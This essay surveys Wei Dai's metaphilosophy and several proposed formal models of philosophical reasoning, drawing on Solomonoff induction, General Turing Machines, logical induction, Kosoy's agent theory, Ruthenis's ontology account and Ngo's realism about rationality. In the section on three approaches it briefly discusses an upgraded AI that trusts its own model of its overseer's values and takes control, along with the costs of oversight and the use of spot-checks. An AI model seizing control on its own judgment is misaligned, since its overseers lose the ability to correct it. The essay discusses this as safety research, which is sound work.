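Commenters also asked how good people are at philosophy. One used the term *self-shadowing* for a blind spot that prevents its owner from noticing it, like that of a Bayesian who keeps defecting against copies of itself. People could have many such blind spots and never know. Dai agreed that nobody could rule this out, but thought there was a reasonable chance that people have none, because a single ability to philosophize might overcome them all. Someone proposed instead that people rely on many unrelated rules of thumb, which rarely all fail in the same place. Dai asked what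 decides between the rules when they conflict, and whether that should be called philosophical ability. The reply was that perhaps nothing central decides. Stronger rules might just override weaker ones, or the whole set might settle into a balance. A programmer would then have many rules to look for instead of the single ability Dai suggested.

### Three ways to build a philosophical AI

By 2013 Dai's case for metaphilosophy hardly depended on the universal prior. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (Dai, 2013) concerns an AI powerful enough to decide what happens to the universe. Such an AI needs to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, a question of moral philosophy that in turn depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It also needs sound decision theory, epistemology and philosophy of mathematics, or it may keep making bad decisions forever. An AI with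 a flawless theory of induction would still need nearly all of this philosophy.

Dai saw three ways for its builders to respond. They could solve the problems themselves and program in the answers, which he called *normative AI*. This would be difficult because philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries, and the builders would have to foresee every philosophical question the AI might meet. They could instead use the black-box design, which consults human philosophers, or the white-box design, which runs philosophy as an algorithm. Dai acknowledged that any superintelligent system might turn to philosophy on its own, but he saw no way to be confident of this in advance.

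Dai objected that black-box designs are hard to debug because nobody understands them. The designs he knew of also seemed to need superhuman power before they could solve any philosophical problem. One commenter proposed an AI whose goal is whatever a simulated team of human researchers eventually decides. The AI could protect this goal long before it knew what the team would say. Dai replied that the AI would have to acquire enormous computing power before it could run the simulation, so no one could safely check beforehand that the team would give sane answers. The commenter suggested waiting until people had built and tested brain simulations themselves. Dai thought cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive first.

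Dai then had a longer exchange with a commenter who had his own black-box designs, in which an AI tries to give answers that a human overseer would approve. Dai said that a person in the AI's place could ask, "What would I think?", but an AI without philosophical ability would have to model the overseer's philosophical mind from scratch, which he considered a superhuman feat. The commenter asked him to imagine working for a superintelligent alien with unfamiliar values. Dai could serve it well, the commenter argued, by gathering resources, avoiding anything it would find terrible and leaving it in control. Dai agreed, as long as he stayed less intelligent than the alien. If the alien upgraded him, he said, he might trust his own picture of its values, take over to save time and be disastrously wrong on some fine point.

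The commenter answered that each upgraded version follows one that is nearly as clever, and the earlier version can warn of the flaw or help contain the damage. Dai remained sceptical of all such reasoning about very powerful systems. They also disagreed about how much efficiency would be lost to careful oversight. The commenter thought it might be 1%, while Dai thought that explaining an improvement to a cautious overseer could easily take more work than inventing it. Random checks might help, because if the overseer demands a full explanation once in 10,000 cases, the explanation can take a hundred times as much work as the improvement and still add only 1% on average. But the AI would still have to work out what the overseer *would* think of every proposal, as Dai pointed out, and a careless rival could skip that work.

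Dai found the white-box approach the most promising of the three, but he was not optimistic about it. Few people had tried to solve metaphilosophy, so there was no strong evidence that it was beyond human ability, but there was no visible progress either. The approach appealed to him because builders could start with a weak version, raise its power slowly and fix mistakes while it was still too weak to outwit them. They would expect its philosophy to improve as its power grew. This test assumes that the builders can recognise better philosophy. They could for a while, but the AI is supposed to surpass them, and philosophy has no clear outcome, like checkmate in chess, by which they could still judge it.

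Another reader of *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* doubted that a white box is possible, and used the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion* as an example. Plausible assumptions seem to imply that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a way out because the conclusion conflicts with their values, not because it breaks a rule of logic. An algorithm for philosophy would need those values built in, but it is also meant to find out what people value. The white box would then become a mixture of the other two designs.

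The objection is strong for ethics but weaker for the busy beaver bets or the counterfactual mugging, where agents with quite different goals would all like to avoid losing money. The reader extended it to epistemology, arguing that classifying anything requires choosing which properties matter. Someone asked whether Solomonoff induction has the same problem, since a program's length depends on the language. It does, because someone has to choose the universal machine, which determines the language.

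Dai favored none of the three and wanted people to become more intelligent first, for instance through embryo selection. Raising intelligence is the kind of scientific problem people are fairly good at solving, and they don't have to get it right on the first attempt.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Six years later, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) presented the same worry as a separate reason to think AI is dangerous. A good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and people find those questions hard. An AI could therefore bring about a bad future even if it did what its designers intended in every other respect.

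Dai listed the three approaches again and added two that other people had suggested. Humanity could stop technological progress after AI but before settling space, and spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy. Or AIs could stay under their users' control and protect people who care about philosophy until those people have worked out the answers. Dai thought that competition, coordination failures and people's vulnerability to error and manipulation would make each of the five hard to achieve. One commenter distrusted any claim, outside mathematics, that something can happen in only a limited number of ways. The list's growth from two options in 2010 to five in 2019 supports this doubt. It also changes metaphilosophy from one of two options that builders must choose between to one of several that might work.

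The argument assumes that philosophical mistakes would be harmful and hard to reverse, which is much more plausible for a system that has taken control of the future than for one its users can replace next year. It doesn't depend on any premise about zero priors or uncomputable physics.

### How Dai came to metaphilosophy

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2023) lists the subjects that had absorbed Dai, with his approximate age when he took up each one. He started with science at 10 and the philosophy of science at 15. At 20 he moved to probability theory, because Bayesian probability and the universal prior seemed to him an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. He took up decision theory at 25, metaphilosophy at 35, and at 45 the question of why almost no one else was working on metaphilosophy.

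The universal prior is important to the story because it persuaded him for a time that a large philosophical problem had a mathematical answer. As he tells it, he was unsettled by puzzles about copying, forgetting and *indexical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. He doesn't say that the prior's failure on uncomputable worlds made him look elsewhere, and his summary doesn't mention the aliens, Tarski or the Berry paradox.

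Suppose someone puts you to sleep, makes nine exact copies of you and wakes all ten people in rooms that look identical from the inside. One room's door is painted blue on the outside. You may know every fact about the building and still not know whether your own door is blue. The probability seems to be one in ten, but the answer is less obvious if the experimenter makes the copies only when a coin lands heads, because people disagree about whether waking up is then evidence for heads. Philosophers call reasoning about such questions *anthropic reasoning*. A prior over possible worlds can't settle them without a rule for locating the observer within a world.

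Dai looked for a clue to where probabilities come from in the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who had connected them to decisions. Updateless decision theory dates from this period. When a commenter in 2010 guessed that the idea grew out of human feelings about pride and honour, Dai replied in the thread under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that it first came to him while he was trying to figure out anthropic reasoning. An updateless agent that is one of ten copies can ask which policy would be best for all ten to follow, without deciding which copy it is. He and others made progress, but decision theory also proved hard to finish, so he asked where decision theory comes from. Since it comes from philosophers doing philosophy, he wanted to know what they were doing. He also thought that AIs might need to be good at philosophy.

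Dai's summary, written at 45, of choices he made at 20 and 35 is probably tidier than the choices were. The 2010 post is better evidence of what he was thinking around the time of the turn, and it features the universal prior prominently, as one of two examples of a theory that people had outgrown. Together, the two texts suggest that Solomonoff's theory gave Dai an early model of success and later a clear example of an ideal whose own rules provide no way to criticise it. Even without the theory, anthropic puzzles, decision theory and the problem of specifying human values would have given him reasons to go on. Neither text shows how far the theory influenced anyone else. Dai estimated that at each step, 90 to 99% of the people who had come that far went no further.

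He described the positions of four people he knew, without naming them. One expected the first advanced AI to upload human minds quickly and then leave the philosophy to those uploads. Another kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things. A third thought it was important and neglected but felt better suited to working on how to make AIs do what people intend. The fourth was fairly sure that making an AI good at philosophy would not be hard, and had an idea for how to do it, but was too busy to publish it.

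A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* offered less flattering explanations, suggesting that the subject is so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up there, and that people reason badly through long chains of abstraction with no contact with reality. The commenter also thought there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and expected to learn more philosophy by building a company. Dai couldn't see which philosophical questions a company would help answer, but he accepted that there might be no correct method and wished more people would study that possibility. Another reader thought the work would be more urgent if there were no right answer for an AI to find, because people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing the reasoning over.

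Dai has since set a high standard for success. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he asked for an account of the right way to deliberate about values and similar topics that is "so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it". In 2023 he admitted that he wasn't making much progress by himself.

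## Proposed formal models of philosophical reasoning

Dai wanted an account of philosophy that would convince everyone. Nobody has produced one, but he and at least three others have sketched formal or partly formal models of what philosophers do. Solomonoff induction gives an idea of how much a finished model would contain. For prediction, it supplies:

- a space of hypotheses (every program for a universal Turing machine)
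- a weighting (2 to the minus program length)
- a rule of revision (Bayes' rule)
- a measure of success (how close each forecast comes to what happens next)
- a guarantee (the limit on total error for any computable source).

Models of philosophy might have different parts, but programming one would require knowing what the system considers, what makes it revise its conclusions, and how to tell whether it is doing well.

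### Answers that can always change

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions that confuse them or that they have no established method for answering. He suspects that philosophy can solve any kind of problem but is painfully slow, so it is better used to find faster methods. For example, people used it to work out how to do science, instead of settling each question about nature by philosophical argument. Solving metaphilosophy would similarly give them a faster way to answer philosophical questions.

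For a formal comparison he chose the *General Turing Machine*, from Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). The machine behind the universal prior prints on a one-way tape and cannot change a bit once it is printed, whereas a General Turing Machine can go back and overwrite or delete its output. It solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and leaves the right answer on the tape. It may run forever, and nothing indicates when it has made its last edit.

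No ordinary program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program p, whether p eventually halts. A General Turing Machine can do this in a weaker sense because it can revise its output. It writes "never halts", runs p, and changes the answer to "halts" if p halts. The machine makes at most one edit and always ends up correct, but someone reading the tape may not be able to tell whether the current answer is final. If p halts after a billion steps, someone who looks after 999 million steps sees "never halts", just as they would if p ran forever.

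A reader who knows the method can at least trust the answer "halts", because the machine never changes it. Other problems need more edits. Suppose the question is whether a string of 50 bits is exactly one complete program for some other machine. The General Turing Machine writes "no" and runs the other machine on the string. It changes the answer to "yes" when the other machine has read all 50 bits, but this is provisional too, because the answer changes back to "no" if the other machine tries to read a fifty-first.

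Dai sees the same pattern in philosophy, where people keep changing their minds in response to new arguments and never know when they have reached the right answer. A long period of agreement proves little. A commenter on the post gave the example of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which by the commenter's count stood for 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples.

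Dai also compares philosophy to a debate with no fixed number of rounds. In mathematics, someone who claims a theorem can end the argument by producing a proof, which others can check step by step. (Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP.) In practice, finding and fixing a gap in the proof may take another round or two. Philosophers have no agreed axioms to check a step against, so an objection may defeat any step, a reply may defeat the objection, and so on.

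Extra rounds of debate can help a judge answer harder questions. A weak chess player can check a claim that White has checkmate in one move by looking at the board. To judge a claim that White can force checkmate in five, the same player would need to hear Black's best defence, White's answer to it, and several more exchanges. Dai reasons that if philosophy can solve problems of every kind, no fixed number of rounds will be enough for all of them.

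Dai later named Yudkowsky's 2016 post "Four Layers of Intellectual Conversation" and the 2018 paper "AI Safety via Debate" as likely influences on this idea. In the paper, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both works emphasize how much can be achieved with many rounds, and Dai wondered whether the post had influenced the paper, which doesn't cite it.

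One commenter rejected the inference about difficulty, arguing that philosophers only have to find methods for solving problems and needn't solve the hardest problem themselves. Dai's own remark about using philosophy to find faster methods gives this objection some support.

As a model, the General Turing Machine leaves out most of what a programmer would need. The machine for the halting problem has a definite reason to edit its answer, namely that p has halted, and a mathematical fact makes the final answer right. Dai's comparison supplies neither for ethics or decision theory. (He also divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, judging them and changing how one does both, but mainly to explain his doubts about copying it with machine learning.)

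### What the comparison with Solomonoff induction adds

Solomonoff's forecasts are limit-computable, so they behave like the output of a General Turing Machine. Leike and Hutter call a program that approximates such a quantity an "anytime algorithm" because it gives a preliminary answer whenever someone stops it.

Dai's comparison therefore puts philosophy in the same class as ideal prediction. This is mildly encouraging for the white-box approach, since an ideal philosopher in that class would be no harder to approximate, in principle, than an ideal predictor. But it also means the comparison doesn't identify anything special about philosophy. Nor does it provide a method, since no one could work out how to make the best forecasts just from knowing that they are limit-computable.

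The comparison also assumes that the edits eventually stop. Some questions have a right answer that no General Turing Machine can be relied on to reach, such as whether a given program will print infinitely many bits. A machine could write "yes" each time the program prints a bit and "no" each time it pauses. But if the program keeps printing and pausing forever, the answer will never stop changing, and no other method works for every program. This affects Solomonoff induction. Leike and Hutter considered a version of the universal prior that leaves out programs that print only finitely many bits, and proved that for some universal machines it isn't even limit-computable.

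If some philosophical questions are like this one, people could argue about them forever without settling on an answer, even though right answers exist. There is also no general way to tell in advance whether this will happen. Schmidhuber proved that no General Turing Machine can determine which General Turing Machines settle, even with no limit on how many times it can revise its answer. Suppose that one machine, J, could. Someone could then build a second machine that runs J on the second machine's own program. The second machine would keep changing its output while J's current answer is "settles", and leave its output unchanged while J's answer is "never settles". Whichever answer J ended with would be wrong. Anyone who proposed a General Turing Machine as an algorithm for philosophy would therefore need an argument specific to that machine to show that its output would ever stop changing.

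Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must be limit-computable to be useful for guiding research, because ordinary computers can't approximate anything beyond that. AIXI isn't limit-computable when it plans for an endless future. One reason is that when two actions have exactly equal value, a program that compares better and better estimates of them may keep changing its preference forever. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. (They also had to change the definition of value, because the usual one considers only futures in which the agent survives forever.) A philosophical machine might need a similar margin. If asked which of two equally good theories is better, it could go back and forth forever, but it might settle on an answer if it only had to name a theory close to the best.

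The weighting is a further difficulty. Solomonoff's prior dominates every computable distribution, but no limit-computable prior dominates every limit-computable distribution. Schmidhuber gives a proof of this by Hutter. Given any limit-computable distribution P over the positive integers, we can divide the integers into blocks, with at least 2n integers in the nth block, and find the integer in each block to which P gives the least probability. The 50th block has at least 100 members, so its least probable member has at most a hundredth of the block's probability. A rival distribution can give that integer 50 times as much probability as P does, give the rest of the block none, and still use no more than P did. In the nth block, the rival gives the chosen integer n times as much probability as P does, so no constant factor covers the difference across all blocks. The rival is also limit-computable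 because, with some care over near-ties, a program can approximate it whenever it can approximate P.

The construction resembles Dai's second version of the Berry argument and has the same implication for models of philosophy. Such a model can include every hypothesis that a General Turing Machine can describe, but no General Turing Machine can describe a weighting that is fair to all of them.

### Logical induction as a test of reasoning

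Like Dai's imagined machine, a logical inductor revises its answers forever and gives no sign when they have settled, but its revisions must also meet a precise condition. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) designed it for logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction*, so its answers are probabilities for mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) gives a shorter account of the condition, which is stated in terms of a stock market.

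- A *deductive process* is a program that adds newly proved statements to a list each day.
- A *market* is a computable series of price lists, one for each day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement.
- A *trader* is a strategy that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell. It has to work quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.
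- A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The possible values are those that the list of proved statements has not yet ruled out.

A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader exploits it, and a market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose the deductive process will eventually prove every statement in some easily recognisable series, but the market prices each one at $0.30 until its proof arrives. A trader buys one share for $0.30 and gains $0.70 when the proof arrives and the share becomes worth $1. It then does the same with a later statement. Because it holds only one unproved share at a time, it can never be more than $0.30 down overall, and after 1,000 proofs it has gained $700. Its gains have no limit, so the market fails. To pass, the reasoner has to recognise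 the pattern and raise its prices before the proofs arrive.

The waiting matters because a trader that bought a new share every day while the proofs took longer and longer would hold more and more unproved shares. Its possible losses would then also be unlimited, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

Other good properties follow from the same condition. If a price swung between $0.40 and $0.60 forever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, so every price has to converge. If the price of an unrefuted statement fell towards zero, say to $0.50, $0.25, $0.125 and so on, a trader could buy one share at each price. The shares would cost less than $1 in total, but their possible value would grow without limit, because nobody has shown that the statement is false. The price therefore has to stay above some positive level unless a refutation arrives. And if the digits of π show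 no pattern that a fast program can find, the market has to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about $0.10 for large n.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any deductive process, some computable market meets the logical induction criterion. They listed twelve properties people have wanted in a reasoner with limited time to think. They designed logical inductors around only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow.

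One of these properties is relevant to Dai's story about the aliens' black box. If a program can list a set of statements, possibly infinite, that is consistent with the background theory, a logical inductor's probability that they are all true stays above some positive level. "The box is right about program 1", "the box is right about program 2" and so on form such a list. A logical inductor can therefore give positive probability to the claim that the box solves the halting problem, which the universal prior rules out. In the limit, its probabilities also dominate the universal prior on questions about an unknown string of bits. However, Dai's general argument from Tarski's theorem still applies to the inductor's own language.

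Garrabrant and colleagues intended all this for mathematics. In *My take on agent foundations*, Alex Zhu (2018) saw it as progress towards a formal account of philosophical skill. He understood the purpose of agent foundations to be specifying what that skill consists of, though he had not discussed this interpretation with MIRI. He considered the criterion more important than the algorithm that meets it, which is impractical and mainly useful for showing that a reasoner can meet the criterion. He thought an AI that reasoned well would satisfy the criterion but work quite differently inside, and might even consist of neural networks.

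Zhu's central claim is that *epistemic pits*, errors from which a reasoner never escapes, correspond exactly to patterns in prices that a trader could exploit forever. If he is right, the vague question of whether a reasoner will get permanently stuck can be made precise by asking whether it meets the criterion.

The correspondence is good for mathematical patterns but less exact than Zhu suggests. A reasoner can be permanently wrong about a pattern that only a very slow program could detect and still count as a logical inductor. It can also be wrong for any finite time before it improves. For example, a market that prices every statement at $0.30 for a billion days and then copies a logical inductor is itself a logical inductor, because trading on a finite number of days can't produce unlimited gains. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately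 impractical" and note that its good properties may take a very long time to appear.

Philosophical questions raise a more basic problem, since traders collect their winnings only when the deductive process settles a statement. Suppose the market includes shares in Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion about vast populations, and no proof ever settles it. Traders can't exploit a price that stays at $0.10, or one that stays at $0.90, by trading in those shares alone. A trader who keeps buying them to profit if the claim is true risks ever larger losses if it is false. The criterion excludes certainty and requires the price to fit with the prices of related claims, but it doesn't determine which answer is better. Using it as a full test of philosophical reasoning would require the piece that was missing from the start, a process that delivers philosophical verdicts.

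### Rationality or philosophy

In the discussion under Zhu's post, Dai objected to the word "metaphilosophical". He said MIRI was doing philosophy to understand decisions and logical uncertainty, not studying how anyone does philosophy. He added that MIRI could solve every problem on its agenda and still be unable to build an AI with philosophical competence.

Zhu answered that there are no sharp boundaries between rationality, philosophical competence and metaphilosophical competence, so that enough of any one brings the other two. He described philosophy as a special case of science. The data are people's intuitions about what a concept should mean, and the hypotheses are definitions or principles meant to fit them. The data are unusually sparse and noisy, and part of the skill is knowing which intuitions to ignore. One of his examples was logical induction, where the list of desirable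 properties is the data and the criterion is the hypothesis. Utilitarianism and deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) are also hypotheses, and each fits a good part of our moral intuitions but has serious shortcomings.

This reply is a more promising model of philosophy than the criterion itself. It has hypotheses, a preference for simple ones and a reason to revise them, so it looks much like Solomonoff induction. The two differ in how they weigh simplicity against fit. Suppose one moral theory takes 100 bits to state and conflicts with two of our intuitions, while another takes 140 bits and conflicts with none. The shorter theory wins by 20 bits if each conflict counts as 10 bits of evidence against a theory, but loses by 20 if each counts as 30. In Solomonoff induction, nobody has to choose this number, because each hypothesis gives the data a definite probability.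 Utilitarianism doesn't imply how likely people are to have anti-utilitarian intuitions. To calculate the penalty, a utilitarian would need a separate theory of how moral intuitions go wrong, and that theory would be just as open to dispute.

Dai's own doubts were about where the data come from. People's intuitions differ, and good intuitions seem important to being a good philosopher, but rationality doesn't obviously supply them. He also thought it was possible to have some of the three abilities without the others. Someone might discover an algorithm for philosophy but be unable to run it efficiently. A robot might have a module that works out what rationality requires but is connected only to a loudspeaker, so the robot would describe rational behaviour perfectly without ever behaving rationally.

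Another participant thought Zhu had misjudged MIRI's motives. Zhu hoped researchers could use such criteria to verify formally that a system had the properties they wanted. The participant replied that conceptual clarity was a main aim of the research but formal verification wasn't. The participant compared AI developers to people trying to build a space rocket before anyone had invented calculus or orbital mechanics. They might eventually get something into space through trial and error, but to succeed on the first attempt they would need the basic theory, mainly so that they knew what they were doing.

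The mathematics favours this reply. A market can misprice everything for any finite time and still satisfy the criterion, so no finite record of a system's behaviour can show whether the system satisfies it. Researchers would have to prove it from the system's design, which would be very hard for a large neural network. Even if they never apply the criterion to a particular machine, it can still help them think about what good reasoning is, as a definition of mathematical proof helped logicians.

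### Starting from a theory of agents

In 2023, Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesian physicalism, proposed a different order of work, in which researchers would first develop a theory of agents and then, within that theory, model agents that reason about philosophical questions. Each model would solve a special case of metaphilosophy. One might describe an agent that invents a theory of agents to improve its own thinking, and another an agent that learns to state its intuitive knowledge formally, including knowledge of its own values.

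Kosoy informally judges a philosophical answer by whether it seems intuitive, consistent and parsimonious after enough reflection, which includes trying the answer on special cases and connecting it to empirical data. Kosoy tentatively matches each criterion to a formal counterpart. Parsimony corresponds to a simplicity prior, as in Solomonoff induction. Intuition corresponds to opaque reasoning at the core of a *metacognitive agent*, one that can reason about its own thinking and improve it. Consistency corresponds to a way of testing hypotheses that the agent has learned, though Kosoy left room for a more elaborate account.

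On this view, formalizing an intuition is a kind of translation from a language inside the agent that nobody can read into one that others can inspect. For example, most English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds odd, but few could state a rule. A linguist who proposes that size comes before colour has translated some of that knowledge, and can test the rule by asking whether speakers agree with it on new phrases.

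Kosoy's approach thus suggests a measure of success, which Dai's comparison with the General Turing Machine lacked. A good philosophical theory would agree with the agent's judgements about new cases, as a good grammar agrees with speakers' judgements about new sentences. But the agent's judgements might be mistaken. If everyone in a society feels that foreigners' pain counts for less, a theory that predicts this feeling perfectly is an accurate translation of a moral error. The demands for consistency and parsimony may expose the error, since an exception for foreigners makes the theory longer, but they may not if the feeling is strong enough to outweigh the extra length.

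One respondent pointed out that intuitions also vary between people, which is one reason philosophers tend to disagree. Anyone who followed Kosoy's plan would still have to choose whose intuitions to translate.

The plan may also look circular, because people have to do philosophy to construct a theory of agents. Kosoy accepted this but thought an informal view of good philosophy was enough to begin with. Anyone who tried to solve metaphilosophy first would also need some view of good philosophy, and so would face the same problem. This is a reasonable defence of the order of work, but it doesn't show that we will learn much about philosophy in general from the eventual models. Kosoy doubted that philosophy is a natural enough category to have a general theory of its own.

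So far the proposal is a research plan, with no theorem comparable to Solomonoff's error bound. The simplicity prior is a candidate for the weighting, but it has the old problem of choosing a language in which to measure simplicity.

### Philosophy as dividing up a subject

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, Ruthenis (2024) argues that philosophical reasoning finds an *ontology*, a set of concepts that splits a subject into parts that people can study separately. Ruthenis starts from the observation, also made by Dai's readers, that successful areas of philosophy become separate fields. Physics began as natural philosophy, and psychology grew out of the philosophy of mind. Once a field has its own concepts, people can work in it without studying the others, as a physicist can work for a lifetime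 without studying psychology.

To make this precise, he borrows an idea from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a system or a group of systems, and let H be a higher-level description. H is a good description if it accounts for everything that the details have in common, so that once we know H, each detail tells us nothing more about the others:

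$$P(L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_n \mid H) = \prod_{i} P(L_i \mid H)$$

For example, one of two coins lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly. The probability of heads is 50% at first, but after one head the probability of a second rises to 82%, because we probably have the first coin. Each toss therefore gives us information about the others. If we then learn that it is the first coin, the probability of heads is 90% whatever the earlier tosses were. The question "Which coin is it?" corresponds to H, and once we know the answer, we can consider each toss separately.

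Ruthenis gives the example of a spinning gear. Small patches of the gear have much in common, but once we know its material and rotation speed, little remains except tiny defects peculiar to each patch. If the facts are instead about different objects, such as individual trees, H is the general concept of a tree. Researchers can repeat the process at higher levels, from particles to atoms, cells, organisms and species. He sees the discipline of philosophy as the attempt to find the highest-level concepts, which divide up the world as a whole.

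A complete copy of all the details would also satisfy the equation, since it would leave nothing unknown. Ruthenis therefore requires an ontology to be much more compact than a full description. It should also predict well and apply throughout its subject. He argues that the phlogiston theory of burning failed this last requirement. Chemists supposed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston, but they could fit the theory to each experiment only by repeatedly adjusting it. Phlogiston had to have positive weight to explain why some materials became lighter when they burned, and negative weight to explain why metals became heavier.

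This account has the clearest measure of success of the four, because researchers can collect new data and check whether the details are independent given H. It also separates philosophical reasoning from other difficult thinking. An engineer who turns the specification of a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers needs great skill, but already has the concepts. Ruthenis counts only the search for new concepts as philosophical, and so finds philosophical reasoning in physics, in research on the inner workings of neural networks, and in some business start-ups.

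He says less about how to conduct the search. He suggests that people generate possible divisions more or less at random and reject the bad ones, but thinks they must also have some way of narrowing the options, or they would never succeed. He also leaves open how to choose the detailed facts. Someone has to decide that a set of objects belongs together before asking what its members have in common. He suggests that one could look for sets that have an informative H, but this amounts to a second search through an enormous space. The account therefore has a goal and a test but mostly lacks a rule for proposing hypotheses, a difficulty Solomonoff avoided by listing every program.

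Ruthenis has no guarantee and relies instead on Wentworth's hypothesis that any efficient agent will arrive at roughly the same concepts, whatever its goals. He cites evidence that different neural networks learn similar features. That evidence supports the hypothesis for concepts such as "tree", but it is much weaker support for the idea that different agents would agree about consciousness or justice. Ruthenis also infers from disagreement that nobody has yet found the right H, and gives psychology's many competing accounts of the mind as an example. But people can also disagree because some have rejected a correct theory, as many astronomers did when Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves.

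The essay also gives a separate account of wisdom, which addresses a weakness that Dai saw in ideal agents. Suppose you are reading late at night before an early appointment and reason that one more chapter will do no harm. You repeat this reasoning after each chapter until 6:40 in the morning. Ruthenis writes that a wise person in the same position a week later would distrust the argument and go to sleep, because they would predict what happens when they rely on arguments of that kind. This lets a reasoner criticize its own methods, which AIXI's formula doesn't allow. But the reasoner has to learn how earlier uses of a method turned out. The reader finds out the next morning, while a philosopher who relies on a bad method of argument may never get such clear evidence.

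Ruthenis extends the model to ethics by treating moral feelings as outputs of learned processes that we can't inspect directly. A person who feels that stealing is bad may object to the unfairness or may just fear being caught. They can find out by imagining a theft that nobody would discover and seeing whether it still feels wrong. They can then generalize from several findings like this, such as a dislike of stealing, killing and making people cry, to a principle against hurting people. Someone could in theory combine the values of many people in the same way.

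Ruthenis acknowledges that, unlike in other subjects, people working out their values sometimes choose to leave out part of the data. They might discount their own violent impulses, or ignore the preferences of violent criminals when considering what their society should aim for. Ruthenis treats this as a decision about which facts to include, after which the search for H goes on as usual. Much of moral philosophy, however, is an argument about that decision. Utilitarians often ask us to disregard the intuition that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, while their critics regard it as some of the best evidence we have. Each side could find an H that accounts for the intuitions it kept, and neither would do better on the test of independence.

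## Whether philosophical reasoning has a compact formal theory

None of these models comes with a reason to think that a theory of philosophy exists to be found. The main encouragement is still Solomonoff's success with prediction, and anyone who relies on that precedent needs three further claims:

- Good reasoning has a short, exact description.
- Philosophy is one kind of reasoning, so a single description could cover it.
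- People can judge whether a piece of philosophy has succeeded, so they can test a proposed description.

### Whether reasoning is more like momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, coined the phrase *realism about rationality* in September 2018 for the view that good reasoning has a short, exact description. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate that followed, the participants couldn't agree on what the dispute was about.

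Ngo compared two useful scientific concepts, momentum and biological fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, but no simple formula calculates an organism's fitness from its traits, because fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. A thick coat, for example, helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in a desert. Realists about rationality think intelligence resembles momentum. Ngo thought it was more like fitness, and this was a large part of his scepticism about agent foundations.

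He listed ideas that seem natural to a realist, including that there is an ideal decision theory, that Kolmogorov complexity is fundamental to the theory of knowledge, and that morality is much like mathematics. He didn't claim they were all false. He also didn't accept AIXI as an example of a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple theory of biology. A complete simulation of physics would contain every rabbit without explaining anything about rabbits, and AIXI's search similarly covers every good strategy without explaining what makes it good.

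His main evidence was that both brains and neural networks, the closest copies of brains so far, are messy. He acknowledged that people cope with many subjects their ancestors never encountered, which suggests some general principle is at work. But animals can also thrive in new habitats, and people don't conclude from this that fitness has a formula.

Ngo wrote the essay after an argument about ethics. He had said that our moral preferences may contain contradictions and that this is fine. A friend replied that one might as well accept as an axiom that 51, which is 3 × 17, is prime. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food. People may want their tastes to be consistent, but they can ignore that wish if their tastes are strong enough. The friend said that a far more intelligent version of Ngo couldn't function with such a contradiction, and Ngo answered that there may be no single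 correct way to make a person more intelligent. If he is right, the question of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection may have no definite answer, which would be a serious problem for any formula meant to give one.

### Replies to Ngo

Kosoy gave the most direct reply, using an analogy to geology. Geologists can have a fairly simple theory of which continents are possible on which planets, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Similarly, a general theory of minds can be simple even if a particular case, such as the human brain, is messy. Kosoy made the same point about fitness, which has a clear definition in terms of an organism's expected number of descendants, even though real organisms are complicated.

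This shows that messy brains are compatible with a simple theory, but not that the theory exists. Kosoy therefore added that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because people need it to work out which physical theory to believe, and that we should expect fundamental things to be simple. Ngo replied that mathematics lets us analyse noughts and crosses even though it is much more complicated than the game, so a method for finding simple truths need not itself be simple.

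Another commenter argued that algorithms tend to become more complicated as they improve. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, while more complicated methods take about n^2.8 and still more complicated ones about n^2.4. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that is a billion, 250 million and 16 million steps. Kosoy thought it likely that either some understandable method comes arbitrarily close to the best possible speed, or the methods keep getting longer without end and mathematicians can prove it. In both cases, people would understand the problem.

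However, they would not understand it in the way Dai needs. Suppose someone proved that better philosophers always require longer programs. That theorem would advance metaphilosophy, but the designers of a white-box AI would still have no algorithm to implement.

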